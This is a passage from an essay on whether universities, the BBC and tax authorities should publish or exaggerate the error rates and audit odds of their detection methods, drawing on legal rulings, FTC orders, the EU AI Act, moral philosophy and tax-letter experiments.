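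For detectors, the model's most serious omission is that an audit never goes against an honest claimant. The model can allow for audits that miss some fraud. For example, the 15% might come from an insurer that checks 30% of claims and catches half the fraud among them. If audits could also go against honest claimants, ambiguity would frighten them too. Someone with a genuine claim for $1,000, who would lose $4,000 from a wrong finding and thinks the chance of one could be as high as 25%, would drop the claim if they judged it by that worst case.

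### The BBC's detector vans

British regulators and judges have ruled on a similar argument about television. A household in Britain needs a licence, which funds the BBC, to watch live television or the BBC's streaming service. Watching without one is a crime, with a fine of up to £1,000 in most of the country. Contractors enforce the system under the name TV Licensing. In *Administering the licence fee*, TV Licensing confirms that detector vans exist and that staff use them only after cheaper methods have failed. It won't say how many vans there are, how often they go out or how well they work.

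People have repeatedly asked for these figures under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a public body refuse if disclosure would hinder law enforcement and the public interest favours secrecy. In *BBC* (2008), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which reviews such refusals, allowed the BBC to withhold the number of its detection devices, how often staff used them and their technical specification. The BBC had argued that the public would think less of the vans if it knew the figures, and that many people would then stop paying. The Register's *BBC's TV detector vans to remain a state secret* reported that the BBC also pointed to blogs and forums where people shared advice on evasion.

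In March 2010 the Commissioner also let the BBC withhold the number of search warrants it had obtained over ten years, a decision summarised in the ICO's *BBC* (2010). The requester appealed to a tribunal and lost. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2013), which allowed the BBC to withhold the number of working vans, quotes the tribunal's reasoning. The judges thought potential evaders would use the number of warrants to estimate their chance of being caught, and were satisfied that "uncertainty encourages compliance".

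This is close to Lang and Wambach's argument, because it depends on people not knowing the odds. The BBC's point about perception is different, because it makes most sense if the public thinks the vans are better or more common than they are, in which case secrecy helps keep that false belief in place.

The BBC has also gone further than withholding information, by refusing to say whether a kind of detection exists at all. Brian Bowditch asked whether it did anything to detect people watching live television online without a licence. He said he wasn't asking about methods, and he worried that identifying such viewers would mean intruding on private communications. The First-tier Tribunal (2012) upheld the refusal after considering evidence that Bowditch could not see. In *BBC (Other) FS50619819* (2016), the Commissioner again allowed the BBC to withhold information about detecting online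 viewing.

The Commissioner did set one limit in the ICO's *BBC* decision of October 2010, ordering the BBC to name the courts where it had applied for warrants after finding that the law-enforcement exemptions didn't apply. An evader would learn little about the odds of being caught from a list of courts, but might learn more from a count of warrants.

Both the Commissioner and the tribunals gave great weight to the interests of people who pay the licence fee. If evasion rises, the BBC has less money for programmes and has to spend more of it on enforcement. This is the best argument against assuming that openness has no downside. The BBC estimated that evasion cost it £173 million in 2006/07. If disclosure raised that by a tenth, which is only a guess, the BBC would lose about £17 million more, or roughly 70p for each of the 24 million or so licences now in force. The Commissioner had confidential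 evidence in both the 2012 and 2013 cases, but the published reasons contain no estimate of how much evasion would rise, so outsiders can't tell whether secrecy saves payers a lot or almost nothing.

Some of the secret figures became public when the BBC released a performance report by mistake. TV Licensing Blog's *BBC Releases TV Licensing Detection Statistics* (2016) drew on that report. The blog is hostile to the licensing system, but the figures are the BBC's own. In the year to March 2015, there were 116 requests to use detection equipment in the UK, 115 of them in England and none in Scotland or Wales. If people at a million addresses were evading the fee, there was about one request for every 8,600 of those addresses. TV Licensing's figures for 2023/24 imply evasion at about three million addresses.

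The risk was also very uneven. TV Licensing Blog's *Surveillance Regulator* (2024) quotes an official inspection report of July 2022, which the blog obtained from the BBC. Every authorisation the inspectors examined concerned people who had no recorded licence and had withdrawn permission for officers to come to the door. People at more than 30,000 addresses had withdrawn that permission. Someone who ignored the letters and didn't know of this option might fear the vans but was very unlikely to meet one. The inspectors also found that few uses of the equipment led to further enforcement, possibly because it was "struggling to keep up with the technological advancements in television viewing".

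### When silence stops being silent

The BBC could mislead people about its vans without saying anything false. It has said it relies on "the public perception that detector vans could be used at any time", according to a post by TV Licensing Blog (2011). Suppose the BBC had parked a marked van on a busy street in 2015 just so people would see it. Passers-by would have concluded that vans regularly patrolled the area, while the BBC knew that staff across the country requested detection about twice a week.

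That display would exaggerate only how often the BBC looks for evaders. Hinting that the equipment works well would be worse for anyone it picked out, and the BBC has had less excuse to do so since the 2022 inspection. TV Licensing comes close to such a hint on its current page, where it calls the vans part of making enforcement "effective and efficient" but refuses to release information about their effectiveness. It also says there that staff use detection only when other methods have failed, which should make readers fear it less.

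Publishing only the frightening numbers can also mislead. TV Licensing has said that its officers "catch an average of over 1,000 evaders every day". In *Do TV licence offences account for one in ten court cases?*, the fact-checkers at Full Fact tried to compare this figure with prosecutions but could not verify it, because the law exempted the necessary data from disclosure. The claim may be true, but an institution that advertises how many people it catches gives up the main moral advantage of saying nothing, which is that it asks nobody to take its word for anything. It also takes on the burden of substantiating its claims.

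### Answering a detector whose error rate is secret

Secrecy about the vans did less harm in court than one might expect, because TV Licensing did not use their evidence there. TV Licensing Blog's *BBC Confirm Detector Vans Never Used in Court* (2011) reproduces a letter in which a BBC lawyer wrote that TV Licensing "has not, to date, used detection evidence in Court". The BBC had at first refused to disclose this. According to the letter, TV Licensing uses detection evidence to apply to a magistrate for a search warrant, then prosecutes with what the search finds. The accused can dispute those findings without knowing anything about the van.

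Innocent households can still be harmed, because TV Licensing searches homes with the police present. The LessWrong post *TV Detector Vans* quotes a 2013 warrant application describing a device that picks up the light a television casts through a window and gives "a confidence factor in percentage terms". The magistrate granted the warrant, and the search found a television. Nobody can tell from one success how often the device is wrong. To know how far to trust a high percentage, a magistrate would also need to know how often the device gives one outside homes where nobody is watching live television.

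Universities have a weaker case for keeping error rates secret. They can ask for drafts or question a student about an essay, but a search can't settle who wrote it as it can settle whether someone has a television. If a disciplinary panel counts the flag as evidence but won't reveal the false positive rate, the student can't argue about how much the flag should count. Bowditch also faced evidence he couldn't see, but he risked only not getting an answer to his question, while a student could lose a degree.

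Defenders of withholding this information can reply that independent inspectors may still examine it. In 2010 the BBC's inspectors praised the authorisations they examined, but in 2022 they criticised both how officials judged whether detection was proportionate and detection's limited success. Such inspections can expose a bad detector or careless managers, but they don't help an accused person unless whoever decides the case sees the inspectors' figures.

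The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for some facts than for others. Anyone who learns that a device detects light through windows can close the curtains. A would-be cheat can use the share of cases an institution checks and the detector's sensitivity to estimate the odds of being caught, but the false positive rate is little help.

An institution could publish the false positive rate and keep the sensitivity secret. TV Licensing visits a sample of households that have said they need no licence, and reports that one in ten of those it contacts do need one. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 1% scanned 1,000 such households. It would wrongly flag nine of the 900 honest ones. If it also caught all 100 evaders, 9 of its 109 flags, or about 8%, would be wrong. If it caught only half of them, about 15% would be wrong. An accused person who knew the false positive rate and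 the base rate could work out that at least 8% of flags were wrong, without learning how many evaders the detector missed.

Publishing the false positive rate would still reveal something, because a very low rate may suggest that the institution has set a strict threshold and misses a lot of cheating. But a would-be cheat who guessed this would not know how much it misses or how many cases it checks, and withholding relies on keeping those two figures secret.

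## The case for publishing error rates and limits

A student who denies using a chatbot can usually offer some evidence, such as drafts or notes. Whether that is enough depends on how much weight the detector's flag deserves, which neither the student nor the disciplinary panel can judge without knowing how often the detector flags honest work. This is the fairness argument for publishing that rate.

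Suppose a panel finds against a student when it thinks cheating is more likely than not. The University at Buffalo uses that standard, according to the ABA Journal, and Mount Royal University says most Canadian universities do too. Suppose also that AI wrote a fifth of the essays in the course, so the odds of cheating are 1 to 4 before a flag. A flag multiplies those odds by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. If the sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 1%, a flag raises the odds 80-fold, to 20 to 1.

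The student then produces a full set of drafts. If nine in ten honest students could do this, but only one in ten of those who used a chatbot could, the odds that this student used one fall to a ninth of what they were.

| False positive rate | Chance of cheating after the flag | Chance after the flag and the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 69% |
| 4% | 83% | 36% |
| 10% | 67% | 18% |

With the same drafts, the panel should find against the student if the false positive rate is 1% and clear them if it is 4%. A panel that has heard only "98% accurate" can't tell which rate applies. The calculation assumes that the flag and the drafts are independent evidence. Few panels do arithmetic, but a careful panel still has to weigh the flag against the drafts somehow.

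Giving the error rates only to the university's panel, in confidence, only partly solves the problem, because the student often knows something the panel doesn't. Turnitin measured its false positive rate on academic papers from before ChatGPT. A student who learned English late, or who followed a rigid template from their department, could argue that the software is more likely to flag their honest work than those papers, but only if they know which texts the vendor tested. They therefore need to know the limits of the test as well as its result. Jason Ostendorf, an appellate lawyer whom the ABA Journal interviewed, advises accused students to ask immediately for the evidence and the methodology, but a university that keeps both secret has little to give them.

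### Defending a policy to the people it deceives

Philosophers have an objection to overstating that applies even if no panel makes a mistake. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that a political act affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains the test through Kant's examples, in which announcing a plan would ruin it. A large state can't announce that it means to absorb a small neighbour, because the other small states would unite against it. Overstating seems to fail the test in the same way. If a university wrote "We exaggerate our detector's accuracy so that you will be afraid of it", students would stop being afraid.

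However, Kant's test also rules out some actions that are not unjust. The encyclopedia gives the example of police planning an operation against a local mafia, who would hide if the police announced the date. The police can instead announce a general policy of making surprise raids. A defender of overstating could likewise announce that "institutions may mislead people about enforcement when this prevents wrongdoing". That principle might be general enough to pass the test, and Kant gave no rule for how general a principle has to be.

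The philosopher David Luban suggested revising the publicity test so that a policy fails only if people who knew about it would defeat it for morally good reasons. Gangsters who hide from a raid have no such reason, and neither do cheats who stop worrying about a detector. But if a university admitted that it exaggerated, honest students would also contest their flags with more confidence and panels would stop deferring to the software, both for good reasons. Overstating therefore fails Luban's version of the test because the truth would help innocent people.

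Withholding detection figures passes this test fairly easily. The BBC openly says it keeps its figures secret, and loses nothing by saying so. The encyclopedia takes a similar view of officials who refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, as long as the public can debate the grounds for refusing and some procedure checks each refusal.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, wanted principles of justice to be public in a strong sense. Everyone should know them, know that others know them, and be able to find out what they require and check whether people comply. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so applying his idea to a university's software stretches it, but it does show a problem with withholding error rates. A rule that panels should weigh each flag by its reliability is hardly public if a student can't find out how reliable flags are.

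The best philosophical support for overstating comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. He thought that an act that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done in secret, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A dean who agreed would exaggerate and never admit to the policy. Philosophers still argue about this. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) defends against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer the requirement that moral rules be fit for teaching and for justifying one's conduct to others. Even a follower of Sidgwick has to weigh the harm of wrongful findings, and the policy makes that difficult by hiding the error rates that would help reveal them.

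Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) starts from a strong presumption against lying, which *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* calls the principle of veracity. To overcome it, a liar must be able to defend the lie openly to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. The same exposition describes a doctor who truthfully tells a patient that the test results will come tomorrow, but acts cheerful despite bad early signs. A university that announces "advanced AI detection" after disappointing trials misleads people in much the same way.

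### Could students agree to a bluff?

Bok accepted that people can consent in advance to some deception. She gave the example of unmarked police cars. Voters know that such cars exist and can debate whether to have them, although no driver knows which cars they are. Students might also vote to let their university exaggerate how well AI catches cheating, because most of them are honest, would gain from less cheating, and would never be flagged.

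Suppose the exaggeration reduces cheating enough to make each honest student's degree worth $20 more. The detector wrongly flags 1% of honest students. Because panels believe the exaggerated claim, they find against 30% of those students instead of 5%. If a wrong finding costs $20,000, the exaggeration costs each honest student, on average,

1% × 25% × $20,000 = $50

Students should vote no. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the average cost is $5, and they should vote yes. So it is not absurd to consent to a bluff. But students could vote sensibly only if they knew the false positive rate, and a university that told them would already have disclosed the number that matters most to the accused.

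The expected cost also varies from student to student. A student whose honest writing sets off the detector 5% of the time would bear an expected cost of $250 for the same $20 benefit. A majority who expect to be safe can't consent on that student's behalf, so the university would need the agreement of the people it may wrongly accuse. Unmarked police cars don't raise this problem, because hiding a car doesn't make the speed gun's reading more persuasive in court. The closest university equivalent to unmarked cars would be a vote to keep secret which essays the university checks.

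### What American law forbids

The FTC treats an unsupported accuracy claim as deceptive when a vendor uses it to sell a detector. In April 2025, it announced its complaint against Workado over the 98% claim, along with a proposed settlement, and it issued the final versions on 21 August. The FTC's *Complaint* lists a student being wrongly accused of cheating as one possible consequence of relying on such tools. Workado had boasted on its website that the detector would "even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". It also offered a paraphrasing tool to fix whatever the detector flagged.

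The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence each time it makes or repeats a claim about how well a product detects AI-generated text or images. Workado must also keep its test data, its counts of right and wrong classifications, and its reasons for thinking the test suited how customers would use the product. The test on research abstracts would have been hard to justify under that last requirement.

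Workado has to email its subscribers about the settlement and file a compliance report one year after the order and each year for the next three years. The order lasts at least 20 years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, did not have to pay anything. The FTC warned that each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088. The order does not require anyone to notify students or writers whom Workado's subscribers may have judged by its scores.

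The order also doesn't require Workado to disclose how well its detector works. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The second group also wanted Workado to publish its detector's efficacy. The FTC refused both requests, saying that a ban on unsupported claims was enough. Its analysis of the proposed settlement had said Workado would have to post online a summary of the evidence behind any claim. The order it issued in August contains no such requirement, although one clause still refers to the missing provision by name.

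The FTC brought a similar case in late 2024 against Evolv, whose AI-powered weapons scanners were used in more than 800 American schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC didn't explain in its announcement whether this meant that half of harmless visitors set off the alarm or that half of the alarms were false. These two rates could be very different.

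Evolv's proposed settlement would specifically forbid the company from misrepresenting false alarm rates and would let certain schools cancel their contracts. A scanner's false alarm is easier to disprove than a false flag on an essay, because a guard can open the bag. Both cases concern what a vendor tells its customers, so neither settles what a school may tell its students.

### What European law will require

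The EU's AI Act will go further for some detectors. It classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including monitoring students for cheating during tests and filtering or evaluating job applicants. The main rule, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that a high-risk system's instructions for use must declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under *Article 13*, also on the Commission's site, the instructions must also cover the system's limitations in terms that the school or employer using it can understand.

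These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

Vendors will also have to file electronic instructions in an EU database, according to the European Commission's *Annex 8* page, and most of that database will be public, according to the Commission's *Article 71* page. An accused student could then look up the declared figure without the university's help. The Act exempts law enforcement and migration systems from filing instructions, so lawmakers allowed secrecy in policing, where the BBC's argument is most plausible, but not in exams or hiring.

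Article 15 does not specify which metrics vendors must declare, so a vendor might offer a single accuracy figure, which can hide a high false positive rate. The duties also may not apply to the most familiar kind of detector, software that checks homework or essays after students hand them in. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret exam monitoring to mean supervision of a test, in person or online, which excludes such software.

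The draft would also exempt some software that supports a human supervisor's judgement. In its example, a supervisor already suspects a student and uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The Commission treats this as improving on work a human has already done. But a suspicious supervisor seems especially likely to treat a matching result as proof, whatever the software's error rate.

### Vendors' headlines and their cautions

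Vendors already publish some of their tools' limits, though often well away from their main claims. Turnitin, despite its confidence elsewhere, admits in *AI Writing Detection* that its model may misidentify both human and AI-generated text, and gives this as the reason for its "sole basis" warning. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* goes further and advises instructors to use the score to start a conversation, not to punish. The company adds that it does not determine misconduct and leaves that decision to the instructor.

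The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* reports that Turnitin claimed 98% confidence in its scores, but that the scores appeared to have a margin of error of 15 percentage points in either direction. A score of 50, meaning that the software attributes half the text to AI, could therefore stand for anything from 35 to 65. A score of 30 could stand for 15, which is low enough that Turnitin would now hide the number.

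"Not the sole basis" is good advice, but it leaves instructors to decide how much a score should count. One instructor might want a confession or a matching chatbot transcript before acting. Another might act on the flag and a feeling that the essay is too polished, which is weak support because polished writing may be what triggered the flag. Buffalo's rule that instructors must have additional evidence has the same problem unless the university explains what qualifies. A false positive rate would help instructors decide, since the weaker the flag, the stronger the other evidence needs to be.

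### Two notices to students

The difference between overstating and disclosing is easiest to see in a notice. Imagine a university that checks half of its essays. It has tested its detector on 2,000 essays that students wrote by hand in supervised exams and staff then typed up, and the software wrongly flagged 20 of them. It could write:

> We check all written work with advanced AI detection, which is 98% accurate. If the software identifies your essay as AI-written, you will face a misconduct hearing and must prove that you wrote it.

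Or it could write:

> We check some essays with AI-detection software. In our test on 2,000 essays that students wrote in supervised exams, it wrongly flagged 20, or 1%. We have not tested it separately on students who write English as a second language, and the rate of wrong flags may be higher for them. A flag is a reason to talk to you about your essay. It does not show that you cheated, and we will never decide that you did based on a flag alone. You may bring drafts and notes. We do not publish how we choose essays or what score leads to a flag.

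| Overstated notice | Candid notice | What the difference does |
|---|---|---|
| Checks "all written work" | Checks "some essays" | Stops exaggerating the risk to cheats; matters little to the accused |
| "Advanced" | No adjective | Removes a hint of reliability with no evidence behind it |
| "98% accurate" | Wrongly flagged 20 of 2,000 honest essays | Lets the student and the panel weigh the flag |
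| No test described | Says which essays it tested and which students it didn't | Lets a student argue that the 1% does not apply to them |
| A flag leads to a hearing | A flag leads to a conversation | Keeps a flag separate from a finding |
| The student must prove authorship | The university needs other evidence | Puts the burden of proof on the accuser |
| Silent about what it leaves out | Says what it keeps secret | Withholds some facts without misleading anyone |

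The candid notice leaves out the share of flags that are wrong, because the university doesn't know how many of its students use AI. The university could add an example that assumes that number, but would have to label it as an assumption.

Some universities are already candid with students about AI detection. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* tells students that a high score prompts further investigation, that staff may ask them to explain their argument or show drafts, and that such a request is not an allegation. A university that doesn't yet have error rates can say so, as Melbourne did when it told students that it was still seeking the detector's sensitivity and specificity (the share of honest work that it correctly leaves unflagged), was running its own tests, and would publish the results.

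### What candour gives away

Would-be cheats will read the candid notice too. As with the BBC's vans, knowing the false positive rate would help them little, but knowing the method or the threshold would help them more. A student who knows that staff act on scores above 40 can edit their work until it scores 39.

Some students already check their essays with their university's AI detector before handing them in. In *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report that sellers on popular shopping sites will run an essay through the same detector the student's university uses for a few dollars. Some students submit an essay to these sellers several times, editing it until the score looks safe. Moorhouse and Jia, who teach English at the City University of Hong Kong, can't say how large the market is, but they have seen enough sellers and talked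 to enough students to think the practice is becoming common.

Publishing a threshold would tell these customers when to stop editing, but secrecy hasn't put the sellers out of business. Moorhouse and Jia blame high uncertainty and high stakes for the trade, and they want universities to explain what the scores mean and what they can't show. In their account, some of the buyers are anxious about being misjudged, and clearer rules might give those students less reason to pay.

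The trade in scores also makes flags weaker evidence. In the example of 1,000 essays, the detector flagged 160 AI-written essays and 8 honest ones. If half of those 160 students had bought scores and edited their essays until the detector no longer flagged them, it would have flagged 80 AI-written essays and the same 8 honest ones. The share of wrong flags would have risen from 4.8% to 9.1%. An honest student who never thought of checking their essay would face a panel that still believed the share was 4.8%.

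A university can publish its false positive rate, the kinds of writing it tested and what happens after it flags an essay, while keeping secret its threshold and which essays it checks. The false positive rate depends on the threshold, so the university must publish the rate for the threshold it actually uses. Police can similarly defend surprise raids in public without announcing the dates.

The promise never to act on a flag alone still has a drawback, because it reassures cheats as well as honest students. A cheat who leaves no other evidence has less to fear. The university can't keep the promise secret, because an accused student needs to be able to hold the panel to it. The words "some essays" could be left out of the notice without misleading anyone, but leaving out the promise would make the notice less useful to the people it is meant to protect.

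### Switching the detectors off

Some universities have concluded that even an honest notice isn't enough. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects their statements. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, after estimating that it could have mislabelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted the year before. Yale's teaching centre doesn't endorse AI detection, and Yale has turned off the feature in Turnitin. Cornell says detection is unlikely to provide "a workable solution", and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a university-wide detector. Washington State cancelled its detector in February 2026.

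Mount Royal University, in Canada, argues that a score can't support punishment because it can't meet the balance of probabilities. Mathematically, that is too strong, because in the example above a flag alone makes cheating 95% likely. But that result depends on a known false positive rate, a known base rate and a student whose writing resembles the test sample, and a panel seldom has all three. Mount Royal also objects that the errors fall predictably on particular groups of students, which publishing an average rate doesn't fix.

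Another argument for switching the tools off is that staff may not be able to treat a flag as lightly as the notice promises. An instructor who has seen a high score goes into the conversation already suspicious and may mistake ordinary nervousness for guilt. Moorhouse and Jia also see harm to learning. Their students increasingly revise to lower their AI score instead of improving their argument, and some deliberately add grammatical mistakes. The two lecturers think universities should weigh this damage against whatever deterrence the tools provide, and that disabling them "might be a good way to go".

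A university without a detector can still check whether students did their own work. It can give more weight to supervised exams, question students about their essays, or mark drafts and notes along with the final version. The University of Sydney divides its assessments into "secure" ones, which staff supervise, and "open" ones, in which students may use AI. This removes most of the need to guess who wrote what, but staff have to supervise more work, and a two-hour exam can't replace every long research essay.

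Conversations also take time. At 15 minutes each, talking to all 1,000 students in the example would take 250 hours. Talking only to the 168 whom the detector flagged would take 42 hours and would reach 160 of the 200 who had used AI. If staff instead chose 168 students at random, they would reach about 34 of them. That difference is the strongest argument for keeping a detector and being candid about it. To keep interviewers from prejudging students, the university could include some whom the detector hadn't flagged, without telling interviewers which were which.

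Switching the software off doesn't end false accusations either, because teachers can still suspect the wrong students. In the Twente trial, a human reviewer wrongly suspected an honest student whom the software had not flagged. Checking drafts or questioning students aloud can also mislead, because honest students may not have kept drafts, chatbots can write fake ones, and a student who stammers may answer badly. Few universities have measured how often their teachers' suspicions are wrong, so a student suspected by a teacher may know even less about how reliable the accusation is than a student flagged by a detector.

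## Whether a higher stated chance of being caught deters more: tax experiments

An institution thinking of exaggerating the chance of being caught would want to know whether people respond to how high the stated chance is or only to being warned. Letters from tax authorities are the best available test. A tax authority can write to thousands of firms, choose at random which letter each one gets, and see from its own records how much tax they then pay. The firms' owners risk real money and have years of practice at deciding what to declare. Some authorities have also varied the chance of an audit stated in the letters sent to similar firms.

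*Tax compliance and information provision* (Doerrenberg and Schmitz, 2017) describes a trial in which the Slovenian tax authority told small accounting firms by letter that it would audit 10% of them, and then did. The average income that firms reported rose by 12.6% among those that got the letter by post, 20.3% among those that got it from an officer in person, and 1.9% among the rest. Chance could easily explain these gaps, because the trial had only 142 firms and tax payments vary so much from one firm to the next.

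### The Uruguayan letters

In 2015 Uruguay's tax authority delivered letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms for an experiment reported in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017). The main tax involved was value-added tax (VAT), which firms collect on their sales. The authority could check firms' paper invoices only through an audit, so an owner tempted to under-declare had good reason to care how likely an audit was.

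Most of the firms (16,392) received one of four randomly assigned letters. The standard letter gave general information and told the owner no reply was necessary. The other three added a paragraph in bold type.

| Added paragraph | VAT paid over the next year, compared with the standard letter |
|---|---|
| Audit statistics: the chance of an audit and the usual penalty | 6.3% more |
| A warning that evading tax doubles the chance of an audit | 7.4% more |
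| A list of schools, police cars and homes that less evasion would pay for | 4.3% more, but possibly by chance |

If Uruguayan firms evaded 26% of the VAT they owed, as an earlier study had estimated, the audit statistics cut evasion by about a quarter. Firms also corrected earlier months, which raised late payments for those months by 38%. In the second year the effect fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

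Under the deterrence rule, the audit statistics should have worked by making owners think an audit was more likely or the penalty harsher. Nine months after the letters, the authority surveyed some of the firms to find out. Owners who had read no audit figures put the chance of an audit in the next three years at 40.7% on average, when the true figure was about 11.7%. Owners who had received the statistics put it lower, at 35.2%, and their beliefs about the penalty had barely changed, yet their group had paid more tax.

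The survey is the weakest part of the study, with only 502 usable responses. A third of the owners who had seen no figures answered exactly 50%, which may have meant "I don't know". Without those answers, the group's average was 31.5%, still far above the true figure.

The experiment also tested whether quoting a higher chance of audit raised payments more. To give similar firms different figures without lying to them, the researchers drew a random sample of 50 similar firms for each letter and quoted the audit rate in that sample. The quoted chances ran from 2% to 25%, and a footnote in the letter explained the method. Firms that read the lowest figures, between 2% and 5%, paid 8.8% more than firms with the standard letter. Firms that read the highest, between 19% and 25%, paid 5.6% more than firms with the standard letter. Each extra percentage point in the quoted chance raised payments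 by an estimated 0.03%, while a standard economic model, adjusted to match Uruguay's level of evasion, predicted a rise of 4.55% per point.

### Scarecrows

Bérgolo and colleagues explain these results by probability neglect, which means reacting to a threat without regard to how likely it is. On their account, an owner who imagines inspectors going through the books feels afraid and doesn't calculate the odds. They compare audits to scarecrows, which frighten birds away but can't catch them.

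They also considered whether the letters merely reminded owners of a risk they had forgotten. They rejected this explanation because a reminder should wear off quickly, but the effect lasted for months, and because a reminder of a high risk should have more effect than a reminder of a low one. Two earlier experiments seem to support their view. In Germany, people received letters about a church tax that gave the chance of an audit as 10%, 20% or 50%, and there was no clear difference in what they paid. In Denmark, raising the stated chance from 50% to 100% increased tax payments by only 0.05%, but Danish employers report wages to the tax authority, so the recipients could hide very little.

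Some tax authorities already try to frighten people. A British poster showed a pair of eyes staring through torn paper and told readers they had nothing to fear if they had declared all their income. Bérgolo and colleagues note that such tactics may be ethically questionable, especially if they rely on deception, and may cause taxpayers stress.

The evidence for probability neglect is weaker than the scarecrow comparison suggests. Tax paid rose by an estimated 0.03% for each percentage point added to the stated chance of an audit, but the margin of error reaches 0.49%. At that level, a letter giving a 25% chance would bring in about 10% more tax than one giving 5%, which is more than the whole effect of the audit statistics. The experiment rules out the very strong response that the economic model predicted, but a much smaller response could still tempt an institution to exaggerate.

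A separate part of the experiment compared much higher audit probabilities. The authority told 4,048 firms it considered high-risk that it had shortlisted them for an audit. Half read that it would audit 25% of their group the following year and half read 50%, and the authority had committed itself to auditing at those rates. The estimates imply that firms with the 50% letter paid about 9% more than firms with the 25% letter, but the result is only borderline. Before the letters went out, the firms in the 50% group had been paying nearly 9% less than those in the 25% group, so Bérgolo and colleagues suspect that the later gap is also due to chance. They found no reliable benefit from doubling the stated probability, but they can't rule one out.

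Uruguay's penalties may also have been too mild for the stated chance of an audit to matter. A firm caught hiding $100 of tax had to repay the $100 plus, on average, about $31. If audits find everything, evasion is profitable on average unless the chance of an audit is above 77%, so an owner who cared only about the average would evade whether the chance was 2%, 25% or 50%. Most owners are presumably more cautious, and the economic model allows for that. But the student in the earlier example, who would gain $200 by cheating and lose $2,000 if caught, would stop cheating once the chance of being caught passed 10%. A university's announcement could more easily push that student's estimate above the threshold.

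The paragraph that raised payments was specific, printed in bold type, and sent in a letter the recipient had to sign for. A bare mention of audits was not enough. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study, reproduces the letters in full in its appendix, and even the standard letter refers to inspections and "routine audits". A university may get much less from a line on its website, just as the British benefit offices got little from a scripted warning that most callers ignored.

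### The Bulgarian letters

A larger experiment in Bulgaria suggests the opposite. *How to Improve Small Firms’ Payroll Tax Compliance?* (Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz, 2024) studies a common kind of evasion, in which a firm pays part of its workers' wages in cash and doesn't report that part. In July 2017 the national tax agency, working with the researchers, sent electronic messages to randomly chosen small and medium-sized firms. It told some that it would audit 1% of their group in the coming months, and told others 10%, 40% or 60%. It then carried out audits at those rates. Another group read only that there was "a chance" of an audit, and a comparison group received a neutral message about the agency's website.

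The table shows how much more each group reported in wages per firm per month than the comparison group. Firms owed about 30% tax on these wages.

| Stated chance of an audit | Firms | First four months | First ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,908 | $149 (2.4%) | $115 (1.5%)* |
| 10% | 2,810 | $56 (2.0%)* | $38 (1.9%)* |
| 40% | 1,124 | $219 (5.4%) | $191 (4.9%) |
| 60% | 650 | $333 (5.1%) | $353 (4.8%) |
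| Not stated | 2,757 | $108 (3.3%) | $66 (2.4%)* |

An asterisk marks effects that miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The effects of the 1% message built up over a few months and then faded, while those of the 40% and 60% messages were still visible over ten months. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out every month after a firm's own audit, so the difference wasn't simply because more of the firms in the 40% and 60% groups had been audited.

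Doerrenberg and colleagues used the audit message with no figure to test for probability neglect, in which firms react to the fear of an audit but ignore how likely it is. If firms neglected probability, this message would work as well as the one that threatened a 60% chance. Over the first four months, firms that read the 60% figure reported $221 more per month than firms that read no figure. Over ten months, the difference was $281 per month. The researchers conclude that firms do pay attention to the odds, as the deterrence rule predicts.

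But that comparison is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. Measured in percent, the gap is about 2% and could easily be chance. None of the messages with the other three figures clearly did better than the message with no figure. With four comparisons at the 10% level, at least one such result would appear by chance roughly a third of the time. The differences among the four stated chances aren't statistically significant, and measured in percent, the 60% message did no better than the 40% one.

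The researchers also left out firms that shared an email address with another firm, because some accountants had received conflicting messages for different clients. They decided this after the messages had gone out. Including those firms gives similar results, though some effects are smaller.

The response to the 1% message is hard to explain by the odds alone. Owners of similar firms guessed in a survey that they had, on average, a 47% chance of some kind of inspection, when the chance was about 6% according to the agency's own figures. Owners who believed the 1% message should therefore have hidden more wages, but the firms that received it reported more, at least for a few months. One reason may be that the agency told every firm in the audit groups that it had selected them for "a special investigation", which sounds alarming whatever number follows.

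The smaller effects may not have required threats. The agency sent other firms messages about the public services that taxes pay for, and these raised reported wages by 3.1% over four months, as much as the audit messages did on average. The simplest of them, a reminder that paying tax is a civic duty, still had an effect of 3.6% over ten months. Only the 40% and 60% threats had a larger effect, and the agency backed those with many real audits.

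Together, the two experiments suggest that a specific, official warning deters some evasion even when the stated risk is small. A very high stated risk may deter more evasion, and for longer, but there is little evidence for this.

### What an exaggerated number could add

If the Uruguayan researchers are right, exaggerating the chance of being caught is pointless. Firms that read a true figure of 2% to 5% paid at least as much as firms that read 25%. A university that checks one essay in twenty could say so without weakening deterrence, while a false claim would harm students whom the detector wrongly flags without making others more honest.

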